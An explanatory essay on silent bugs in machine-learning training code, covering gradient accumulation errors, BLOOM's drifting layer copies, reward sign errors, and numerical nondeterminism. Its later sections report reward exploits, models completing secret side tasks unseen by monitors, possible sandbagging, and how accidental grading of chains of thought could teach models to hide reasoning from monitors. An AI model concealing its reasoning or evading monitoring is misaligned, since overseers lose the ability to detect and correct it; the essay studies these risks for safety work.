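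An optimizer keeps a list of the weights it updates. If the program builds the optimizer and then replaces the network's last layer, the list still refers to the old layer. The new layer stays at its random starting values, but the loss still falls because the other layers can learn to produce outputs that the new layer turns into roughly the right answers. The mistake is more obvious when it affects every weight. The slides that accompany *Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, describe a case in which a distributed-training tool rearranged the network's weights, the optimizer's list no longer matched them, and training made no progress.

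Some mistakes come from running operations in the wrong order or mishandling data. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, describe a DeepSpeed case in which the code set the learning rate after the optimizer's step instead of before it, so the optimizer used a default such as 0.001. In Colossal-AI, another distributed training framework, a data loader kept supplying the same prompts. Jiang and colleagues found a user's program that enlarged images to 1024 by 1024 pixels instead of 224 by 224. The network had to process about 21 times as many pixels, and training was much slower, but the loss and accuracy changed much as they would in a working program.

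### The gradient accumulation error

In October 2024 the maintainers of several widely used libraries learned that their code had been averaging losses incorrectly during gradient accumulation, a way of training with batches too large for a processor's memory. The program works through several small batches, adds up their gradients, and only then changes the weights. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives an example with 4 batches of 8 examples per step, for an effective batch size of 32. The result should be exactly the same as from one batch of 32. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) identified this equivalence as the assumption that had failed.

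Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the program computes a loss for each token that the model should have predicted. Suppose one small batch has 10 such tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 90 with a mean loss of 2. The correct average counts every token equally:

(10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / (10 + 90) = 220 / 100 = 2.2

The faulty code took the mean of each batch and then averaged the means:

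(4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0

Both the reported loss and the gradients were wrong. Each token should have a weight of 1/100. In the faulty version, a token in the short batch has a weight of 1/20 and a token in the long batch 1/180, so the token in the short batch counts nine times as much. Training therefore gives too much weight to the contents of short batches.

The two formulas agree if every batch has the same number of tokens. They also agree for image classifiers, where each image has one label and batches are usually the same size, so code that worked for images became wrong when people applied it to texts of different lengths. A loss of 3.0 doesn't look suspicious by itself. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), the evidence of the error was that losses differed between runs with and without accumulation. Hugging Face, which maintains the Transformers library, changed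 the code to add up the losses of all the tokens and divide once by their total number, excluding the padding added to short texts.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) made the error widely known and pointed out that training on several processors involves the same averaging. The error makes no difference when all samples have the same length. The developers of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, cut their training text into samples of 2,048 tokens each, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. The error matters most when people adapt an existing model to conversations or documents of very different lengths, so Unsloth overstated the problem in saying that it harmed everyone's training.

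Hugging Face fixed the code in less than a day but conceded that the issue had been in the library "for some time". The company regarded it mostly as a default that users should have changed. That defence is weak, because the company also wrote that gradient accumulation is supposed to be mathematically equivalent to training on the full batch, and a default that breaks this equivalence is defective.

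### Why the loss still falls

Gradient descent reduces the loss as the code computes it, whether or not the code is correct. If a program doubles every input by mistake, the network can halve the weights that multiply those inputs and produce the same outputs as it would without the error. By contrast, a sign error in a chess engine's evaluation remains until somebody corrects it, although the engine's search may happen to choose moves that avoid the consequences. Because a network can learn to compensate for part of a defect, a falling loss shows that the network is adapting but doesn't establish that the code is correct.

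Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, report an extreme case from Amazon, where they test software for training language models. When one framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 "experts", sub-networks that handle different tokens. The matrices were square, so no check on their shape caught the swap. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 when the model is loaded correctly. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would produce a loss of about 12.2, so the damaged model was worse than random guessing. Yet its loss fell during training, and the run passed checks for training stability.

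The optimizer can hide errors too. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of how large that gradient usually is. If a defect makes the gradient eight times too large at every step, both numbers grow eightfold and the weight moves about as far as it should. Wen and colleagues found an error of this size in one group of weights in the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, caused by software that added up the same gradient across eight processors a second time. The errors no longer cancel when gradients become negligible beside the tiny constant that Adam adds to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and the weights then hardly move. This could happen in the DeepSpeed mode that Tanaka repaired, which also divided gradients by 65,536 to undo a multiplication that had never taken place.

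A loss also covers only what the program includes in it. Developers who train a model on conversations usually use a mask to select which tokens count toward the loss, so that the model learns to write the replies and not the questions. In one framework, the mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply. The model could still learn to write replies, but it got no training in when to stop. The loss could not show the error because the omitted token contributed nothing to it.

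Anyone who looked at gpt-oss-20b's starting loss of 17.08 could have known it was wrong, because OpenAI had already released a working model to compare it with. Developers of a new model have no working version to compare it with. If their loss levels off at 2.31, they cannot tell whether a correct program would have reached 2.25. They can compare the run with earlier runs, but those may have contained the same defect.

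### Noise, bad settings and faulty chips

A disappointing result may come from chance rather than a defect. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and some calculations give slightly different results each time because processors add numbers in a different order. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Pham and colleagues in which identical training runs differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points, even with fixed random seeds. A defect that lowers accuracy by one point could easily go unnoticed amid that much variation.

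Repeating the training helps, but it takes many runs. If the results of one program have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of k runs each has a standard error of √(2/k) points. A one-point loss therefore reaches two standard errors only when k is 8, which means sixteen runs in all. Half of those runs also have to use the corrected program, which is not available until someone finds the defect.

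Looking for a quantity with less noise is often easier. Wen and colleagues compared a training run resumed from a saved state with uninterrupted runs. The uninterrupted runs differed from one another in loss by at most 0.02 per cent, but the resumed run differed from them by up to 3.7 per cent, too much to reasonably attribute to chance. The optimizer had failed to restore its count of the steps it had taken.

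Poor settings are harder to separate from defects because changing a setting can compensate for a defect. Suppose a program adds up the losses of four batches when it should average them, which makes every gradient four times too large. With plain gradient descent, a developer who tries several learning rates will find that a quarter of the usual rate works best. The program then updates the weights exactly as its author intended. The defect remains in the code, and its effect returns when a colleague changes the number of batches from four to eight. Jiang and colleagues describe developers who repeatedly adjust settings and rerun the job while the real cause lies elsewhere.

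Faulty hardware can produce the same symptoms even when the code is correct. A damaged processor may occasionally multiply two numbers incorrectly without reporting an error. To check for this, engineers can repeat the calculation on another machine, with the software set to do its arithmetic in a fixed order. They suspect the hardware if the result changes, and the code if the same wrong result comes back. But some software defects also appear only intermittently. Yu and colleagues describe one in Colossal-AI, where a process that had finished sharing its gradients cleared a common store while other processes might still be using it. Depending on the timing, this could cause a crash, a wrong result or no problem.

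### BLOOM's drifting copies

The best-documented silent defect in a large training run affected BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. BigScience, an open collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, started training it on 11 March 2022 on a French public supercomputer. The run used 384 graphics processors (GPUs) and lasted about three and a half months.

A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, so the software split individual layers across several GPUs. It did not split the normalisation layers, which keep the values passing through the network within a reasonable range and hold less than 1 per cent of the weights. Each GPU in a group kept its own copy of these layers, and the copies were supposed to stay identical.

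The defect was in gradient clipping, which protects training from occasional very large gradients. The program computes the overall size of the gradient, ‖g‖, and if this exceeds a limit c, it multiplies every gradient by c/‖g‖. When computing the size, it should count each shared layer once by skipping the copies on every GPU except the first, but it should include every copy when clipping. Jiang and colleagues show in their slides that the instruction to skip copies was in the wrong branch of the code, so it took effect during clipping. If the limit was 1 and the overall size was 4, a shared weight's gradient of 0.8 was correctly reduced to 0.2 on the first GPU but stayed at 0.8 on the others. Each time gradients were clipped, the copies of the weight could drift further apart.

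The program raised no error, and the loss and accuracy showed no immediate effect. As long as the model ran on the same arrangement of GPUs, each part of a split layer trained alongside its own copy of the normalisation weights and could adapt to it. The problem would have appeared when engineers merged the parts into a single file, which holds only one copy of those weights. They do this when training ends, or earlier if losing a GPU forces them to divide the model differently.

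BLOOM's developers discovered the drift after about ten days, while they were investigating something else. Jiang and colleagues later reproduced the defect in a small language model to measure what merging the copies would have done. After 2,000 training steps, merging raised the loss on test text by 2.74 per cent, and after 4,000 steps the increase had grown to 4.67 per cent. The small model differed from BLOOM in size and trained only briefly, so these figures do not establish how much merging would have harmed BLOOM.

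The published accounts agree on the ten days but differ on how long the repair took. The introduction to *Training with Confidence* reports that diagnosing and resolving the problem took 12 days. The case study later in the same paper reports 9 further days to merge the weights and limit the damage, and the slides report 4 days to diagnose and fix the problem. The dates of the engineers' work fit the shortest figure best, at least for a first remedy. In *Sync layer norm*, thomasw21 (2022) was already working on a workaround on 24 March, thirteen days after training began, and a colleague reviewed it the next day. The longer figures may include repairing the stored weights, which the workaround left for later.

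The workaround averaged the copies of each normalisation layer whenever the model used them. Its first version also had a silent defect. The operation that added up the copies overwrote the original, so each use of the layer replaced its weights with the sum of all the copies. thomasw21 noticed this and made the code work on a duplicate. DeepSpeed's developers eventually corrected the optimizer itself. Jiang and colleagues connect the BLOOM error with a DeepSpeed code change titled *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, whose notes list several separate corrections to gradient clipping.

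Hugging Face, which led much of the engineering, described the training afterwards as "surprisingly smooth and without major problems" and did not mention that the shared layers had drifted apart for the first tenth of the run. It did say that a developer had written the new optimizer at the last moment, that the team was under pressure to start because its time on the supercomputer was limited, and that some problems appeared only when the software ran on all 48 nodes the team was using.

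### What studies of real faults found

The BLOOM error is one of 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues studied. They took 70 from the public issue trackers of software projects, 16 from discussion forums and 2 from industrial reports. User code and frameworks each accounted for 32 per cent of the errors. Mathematical operations, such as routines for multiplying matrices, and hardware accounted for 12 per cent each, compilers for 8 per cent and other causes for 4 per cent. One compiler error came from a missing check in PyTorch's compiler. If a program computed a model's outputs even once without computing gradients, the model stopped updating.

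A developer who finds a silent error should therefore not assume that the library is right. But these percentages do not estimate how often each part fails, because Jiang and colleagues chose well-documented errors with a known cause. Most came from projects' issue trackers, where people report faults in shared software but rarely mistakes in their own scripts. The user-code category also includes unsuitable design choices, such as too high a dropout rate, which are not defects if the developer intended them.

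Researchers began collecting deep learning faults some years earlier, at first looking at all symptoms together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs*, examined 175 bugs in programs built on Google's TensorFlow, about half from the question site Stack Overflow and half from GitHub, where developers share code. Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, covered five libraries, using 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 500 code corrections. Mistakes in data and in program logic made up more than 48 per cent of the bugs they found. Humbatova and colleagues based their taxonomy on 1,059 posts, issues and code changes, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners, because people do not post every mistake online. They then surveyed 21 other developers, and at least half had encountered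 each of 13 of the taxonomy's 15 fault categories.

These studies describe programmers who were learning new libraries and often training a small network on one machine. Today most developers of large models rely on frameworks that divide the work among many processors. Yu and colleagues studied 308 fixed bugs in such frameworks, of which 168 were in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and only 9 in Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Two researchers classified each bug by its symptom and cause. They often disagreed at first, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but scored above 0.9 after discussing their criteria with a third researcher.

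Crashes were the most common symptom, followed by wrong results from programs that otherwise ran normally, and then by failures to build the software. The leading causes were misuse of other software's functions, incorrect implementation, wrong configuration and missing checks on the conditions that code requires. Almost any cause could produce any of the common symptoms, so a developer can infer little about the cause from the symptom. Once somebody had found the right place, 48 per cent of repairs took no more than ten lines. In Colossal-AI, for instance, the developers changed the size of the bundles in which machines exchange data from 12 terabytes to 12 megabytes. About 6 per cent of the bugs stayed open for more than a month and drew more than ten comments.

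*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only silent defects in the tool that rewrites PyTorch programs to run faster. The study started with 2,542 reports from two years. Removing requests for help, crashes, duplicates and cases that the developers had not confirmed or explained left 116 bugs that made a compiled model give wrong outputs without warning. Of these, 44 arose when the compiler translated operations into simpler ones or into machine-level code, 39 in its handling of memory, and 23 when it captured what the user's program was meant to do. In one case, a small program should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on successive runs, but the compiler reused an outdated version of it and the last three results were all 5.

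PyTorch's developers take defects that produce wrong outputs seriously. In the year to April 2025, they gave high priority to 296 reports, 138 of which concerned the compiler. Among those 138, Li and colleagues counted 57 wrong outputs and 58 crashes.

The measured share of silent defects depends heavily on how researchers look for defects. In a 2023 study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks, cited by Wen and colleagues, 24.3 per cent gave wrong results without a crash. But such a study includes only bugs that somebody noticed, and crashes are easier to notice. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues instead used a fixed set of checks to search for defects in three frameworks, testing them with five language models, most of them recent. They compared each part of the training with an independent reference, such as the model's official files, and found 61 problems, of which 32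 were silent. Other people had raised 34 of the 61 first. New models run code that few people have used, so the silent share may be lower in older software. Wen and colleagues also counted one cause in two frameworks as two problems.

Of the 61 problems, 27 came from libraries beneath the framework, which other teams write and release on their own schedules. Wen and colleagues also ran whole training jobs and checked whether they stayed stable and followed their published recipes. These runs were the first to expose 21 of the problems, which were mostly crashes, stalls and exhausted memory, and only one of the 21 was silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were present in runs that passed.

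## Errors in the code that computes the training signal

A network can learn to compensate for doubled inputs because the loss still measures the right thing, but when the mistake is in the loss or reward itself, more training only fits the model more closely to the mistake.

The best-documented cases come from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the program gives the output a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. One common method, which Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, also used, samples several outputs for one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

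Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average of R over the group

Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is ½, so training pushes the first and last answers up by ½ and the other two down by ½. If a mistake adds 5 to every reward, the average also rises by 5 and nothing changes. If it doubles every reward, training takes steps twice as large. But if the programmer reversed the test, so that wrong answers earn 1 and right answers 0, every push reverses direction, and training makes right answers rarer as efficiently as it would have made them more common.

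### Miscoded and misconceived objectives

A reward is miscoded if the code computes something other than the sound objective the developer had in mind. If the code computes what the developer meant, but that is a poor measure of what people need, the reward is misconceived. Even when the code computes what the developer meant, a model can exploit the reward by scoring well in a way the developer did not foresee.

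For example, a developer may want to reward answers of at most 100 words. If the developer types "greater than" instead of "at most", the reward is miscoded. If the code is right but users need longer answers, the objective is misconceived. If the program counts words by looking for spaces, and the model learns to join words with hyphens, it is exploiting the reward. The developer would recognise the first mistake on rereading the line, but rereading wouldn't reveal the second, because the code does what the developer intended.

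*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported two faulty training objectives from one OpenAI project, one misconceived and one miscoded. The researchers paid people to pick the best of four texts, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and then trained the language model GPT-2 to score well with the reward model. The misconceived objective, which was coded correctly, was for writing summaries. The instructions told the labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the model learned to copy whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. The labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the posts and 84 per cent of the articles, but the researchers disagreed with them. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*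 (2019), the labelers wanted to work quickly, and picking copied text was quick.

Some cases are hard to classify as either reward exploits or coding errors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists reward exploits that its monitoring did not reliably detect, such as completing only the part of a task that will be graded. This is an exploit if the developer chose to grade only that part, but a coding error if the developer meant to grade everything and half of the tests failed to load. As with the learning rates discussed earlier, only a record of the developer's intention can show which it was. Yan and Hewitt call a reward misspecified if it favours something other than the true aim of the task, whatever the reason. That definition is sensible for studying the effects, which do not depend on anyone's intentions, but it is less helpful for deciding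 what to repair.

Yan and Hewitt also measured the effect of a reversed comparison. They asked three language models to answer within a word limit and trained two versions of each, rewarding one for staying within the limit and the other for exceeding it. After 120 training steps, the first version never exceeded the limit and the second always did, sometimes writing three times the permitted length. The prompts still asked for short answers, and the models mostly continued to discuss how to keep to the limit in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Across this task and two others, another language model that read the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the outputs that satisfied the wrong reward at the expense of the true one. A developer who reads a model's reasoning to check the reward code may therefore miss an error, although in this case counting the words in the answers would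 have revealed it.

### The sign error of 2019

The miscoded objective at OpenAI affected another task, in which GPT-2 had to continue an excerpt from a book in a "positive and happy" way. Training maximised this quantity:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the excerpt, y is the continuation, and r is the reward model's score. The original model writes y with probability ρ, and the model in training writes it with probability π. The second term penalizes drift from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a continuation, the logarithm is 6.9 and the penalty is 6.9β.

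The penalty keeps the text readable. When Ziegler and colleagues left it out, in a test that used an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With the penalty, the best possible model is the original with its probabilities reweighted by the score:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β)

A continuation that the original would almost never write stays rare unless its score is enormous.

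Somebody then introduced a bug while reorganising the code. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, and that flipping the reward's sign alone would usually produce incoherent text. Their account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R. Negating R turns the penalty into a bonus for drifting, and negating the penalty as well turns it back into a penalty.

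| Signs flipped | What training maximises | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| None | r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent and cheerful |
| The penalty only | r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| The whole of R | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| The whole of R, and the penalty within it | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent, with the worst possible score |
| The score r only | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent, with the worst possible score |

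To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that β is 0.3, that the original model writes an obscene continuation once in 1,000 attempts, and that this continuation scores −3 while ordinary continuations score 0. With the signs in the last two rows, training multiplies the weight of the obscene continuation by e^10, or about 22,000, and its probability rises from 0.1 per cent to 96 per cent. A gibberish continuation that the original model would write once in a trillion attempts remains negligible, even if it also scores −3. With the signs in the two gibberish rows, however, a model that always writes that gibberish earns a bonus of 0.3 × log(10^12), or about 8.3, which is more than it could gain from any readable continuation in the example.

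In their reported sentiment runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β so that the average logarithm was about 10. That much drift allows a model to write exclusively text that the original would have produced once in 22,000 attempts. The penalty could therefore keep the output grammatical while doing little to prevent indecent text.

Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, whatever the mood of the text. A model trained to minimise the score therefore soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues found the bug remarkable because the output was "not gibberish but maximally bad".

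The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished. Labelers could only choose the best of four continuations, so a labeler shown four obscene ones had to pick the least bad. The researchers later suggested that any labeler should have been able to stop the run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can by pulling the Andon cord. An automatic alarm for incoherent text or excessive drift would probably not have gone off, since the text was fluent and the penalty was limiting drift. Unless the code also recorded the score r with the wrong sign, an alarm on r would have gone off, because r must have fallen during training.

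### Graders that saw the reasoning

Anyone who read that model's output could tell something was wrong. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed errors in reward code that had no such visible effect. Anthropic's error had affected three models before the company reported it.

Recent language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers search it, usually with a second model, for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. For this to work, training should not reward or punish what the model writes in the chain of thought. Suppose a model writes "the tests cover only three cases, so I will hard-code those", and the grading program reads this sentence and lowers the reward. The model can regain the reward by giving up the plan or by leaving out the sentence. OpenAI states that it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. The intended reward is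 thus a function g(x, o) of the prompt x and the output o, but the faulty code computed g(x, c, o), where c is the chain of thought.

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them. Anthropic had trained two other Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, with the same fault. Before training, Anthropic had checked its tasks for loopholes and for mismatches between prompt and reward. It fixed many problems this way but acknowledged that the check did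 not catch every faulty task in time.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The company tests whether its models can carry out a secret side task while a monitor watches. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about zero in earlier models to about 3.8 per cent in Mythos Preview. The error alone does not explain this rise well, because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error. Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found no loss of performance, so the model was not hiding useful information in its choice of words. But grading the reasoning would mainly teach a model to leave things out, and the paraphrase test cannot detect omissions.

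OpenAI found its own errors by building an automated system to detect grading of a model's reasoning and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, saw a draft of OpenAI's account and published an assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected models include GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders that could see the reasoning scored 1.5 per cent of the samples.

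OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done substantial harm. Its staff compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, and the two agreed about as often as two graders that did not see it but had slightly different prompts. A standard measure of how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found that measure unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In several other experiments, it graded reasoning deliberately, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than the error had in any released model.

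Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare effects. Two blind graders with different prompts might disagree 3 per cent of the time, so the comparison could easily miss an influence of 1 per cent. In the review's example, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected samples and loses reward each time. The model might learn to stop mentioning it without changing the rest of its reasoning, so the standard measure would stay the same.

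Those samples would be 0.1 per cent of 1.5 per cent of the total, or 15 in a million (the review's figure is ten times too high because of a multiplication mistake). That may still be a lot of training. If the whole run came to ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood Research's guess, the samples would amount to 150 million tokens. OpenAI treats the true size of the run as commercially sensitive and has not published it. Redwood Research put the probability that the error had suppressed worrying statements at perhaps 3 per cent. It added that the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt at a damaging action, so the error would be more likely to hide early evidence that a model has bad aims.

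### Repeated errors as evidence about the developer

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* focuses mainly on whether Anthropic should have caught its errors, rather than whether they did harm. A different technical error had already exposed the model's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, but apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this, rather than because of a coding error. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after noticing the first error in Opus 4.6. A developer that cannot be sure its training went to plan cannot fully trust its safety tests, since training may have taught the model to pass them. The group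 expects such errors to become more likely as AI systems take over more of the development work, and more dangerous as models improve.

It proposed two checks. In the first, a person reads 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8 per cent of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that all 100 examples look clean is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5 per cent, the chance of missing the error is 22 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent it is 99 per cent. An auditor would need about 30,000 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of catching an error that rare, so Redwood Research suggested concentrating some of the audit on the most influential parts of training.

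The second check is easier to automate because a program can repeat it on every type of task, and nobody needs to know the correct reward. The tester changes only the chain of thought in a finished episode and computes the reward again. If the code is correct, g(x, o) stays the same. Language-model graders vary a little from one run to the next, so the tester has to look for differences larger than that variation and could still miss a very weak influence.

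Redwood Research estimated that one person could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of weeks. It also suggested that many groups at Anthropic wrote tasks and nobody was responsible for preventing the error in all of them, but called this wild speculation. The estimates are still plausible, because both checks are simple and OpenAI did build a system that found its errors.

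Later events support the argument. According to the brokerage Webull's summary of Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7 per cent of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of that training may have happened before the company understood the earlier error. Anthropic's new controls are meant to keep the rate below 0.1 per cent. Webull also reported a separate bug in the training data, which taught Mythos 5 some bad behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic caught and fixed it during training. Such a bug could arise if an example shows a bad action followed by an admission, and the code trains the model on both parts instead of only the admission.

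Redwood Research conceded that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview does not depend much on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. Redwood also did not take the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic itself wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent. However, Redwood's concession slightly understates how much Anthropic relied on readable reasoning. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming on some tests, partly because it would have expected to see related reasoning in the transcripts. That inference is weaker if training has discouraged the model from writing such reasoning down.

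Fixing the reward code does not fix a model already trained with it. Anthropic started Mythos Preview's training with reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, and OpenAI trains some models on the outputs of their predecessors. Later models could inherit a habit of leaving things out this way, even if their own graders never saw the reasoning. Redwood Research thought it very plausible that this inheritance matters more than the small share of reasoning that OpenAI accidentally graded. It also pointed out that training on outputs alone can change how a model reasons, and warned developers against focusing too much on accidental grading.

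## When two versions of a model count as the same

People found several of the defects described so far by comparing two programs that should have agreed, such as training runs with and without gradient accumulation, or a framework's copy of gpt-oss-20b and OpenAI's own. They don't need to know the right answer to make such a comparison, but they do need a rule for deciding whether two answers agree. Requiring identical numbers is often too strict, because two correct programs with the same weights and input usually produce slightly different results.

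### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating point, as a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from an AI company, gives an extreme example of the consequences. Here 1e20 stands for 1 followed by twenty zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

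Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the grouping of a sum can change the result. For example, the computer keeps only about 16 digits of 1e20, so adding 0.1 does not change it.

Language models use shorter formats that round more coarsely. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.002 to 1 four times and rounds after each addition, the total stays at 1. If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.0078. The exact sum is 1.008, so the second order is more accurate here, but neither order is a coding mistake.

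Thinking Machines Lab argues that the outputs of language models in use vary because of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. The size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums among a graphics processor's many cores. With a large batch, each core can work out whole sums by itself. With a small one, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. The rounding in one person's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. People commonly attribute the variation to timing instead, because cores can finish in an unpredictable order and the program adds their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models in use, since multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives identical bits every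 time.

The lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting at which the program always picks the most likely token, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

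Those routines do not help when an operator splits the model over a different number of GPUs, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025). Accuracy can change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference at an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

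Whether it is a defect for a server to give different answers to the same question depends on its specification, as it did when Hyatt's parallel chess engine gave two scores for the same position. The variation is acceptable if the specification requires only good answers, but not if it requires the same answer every time.

### Exact, approximate and statistical agreement

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a debugging system used at ByteDance, ranks the usual standards of agreement by strictness. Bit-for-bit equivalence requires every compared number to match exactly. Equivalence within a tolerance allows differences up to a set limit. Statistical equivalence requires only that overall behaviour, such as accuracy or the loss curve, match except for differences due to chance.

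A statistical comparison can miss a defect that affects few answers, or one that the rest of the network compensates for. It also does little to help find the cause, because a loss value combines the results of millions of operations.

A tolerance is hard to choose. Zhou and colleagues point out that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the scores from which a model computes its probabilities but serious in a loss. A tolerance loose enough to allow for rounding may also hide a defect that drops a few rows of a gradient. Small differences can also add up across releases. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, ten successive releases could each pass when compared with the one before, while the last differed from the original by nearly 10 per cent. Engineers can prevent this by comparing every release with the same reference.

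Tightening the tolerance does not help beyond a certain point. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) took two exactly matching runs of a language model and changed one number in one run by the smallest step its format allows. On later tokens, the two runs differed by 69 to 91 per cent as much as an ordinary training program and an ordinary serving program do. Almost any rounding difference therefore produces about the same amount of noise, and a tolerance below that level would reject correct programs.

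Bit-for-bit comparison avoids having to choose how much difference to allow, but it can reject a correct program that adds the same numbers in a different order. It also misses any mistake that both programs share.

### Measuring how much rounding to allow

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure the tolerance instead of guessing it. The tool compares a training program that runs on many GPUs with a simpler reference program that runs on one. It first runs the reference twice, the second time with its inputs randomly changed by about one rounding error. The two runs drift apart as they pass through the network, and the gap at each layer shows how much difference rounding alone can cause there. TTrace then runs the distributed program for one training step, reassembles each intermediate result from the pieces on different GPUs, and flags any result that differs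 from the reference by much more than the gap at that layer.

This works only if layers do not greatly amplify small errors. If each layer doubled them, rounding errors would overwhelm the results long before the end of a 128-layer network. Jiang and colleagues proved that the layers of a newly initialised transformer, the design behind most language models, are very unlikely to amplify errors greatly, so rounding error in the forward pass should grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In their measurements, rounding errors stayed near the size of a single rounding step in BF16, while two bugs they examined closely caused errors about a hundred times larger.

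An error in one layer also makes later layers look wrong. To find where the error started, TTrace overwrites the input of each part of the network with the same numbers in both programs. Only the faulty part then gives a different output.

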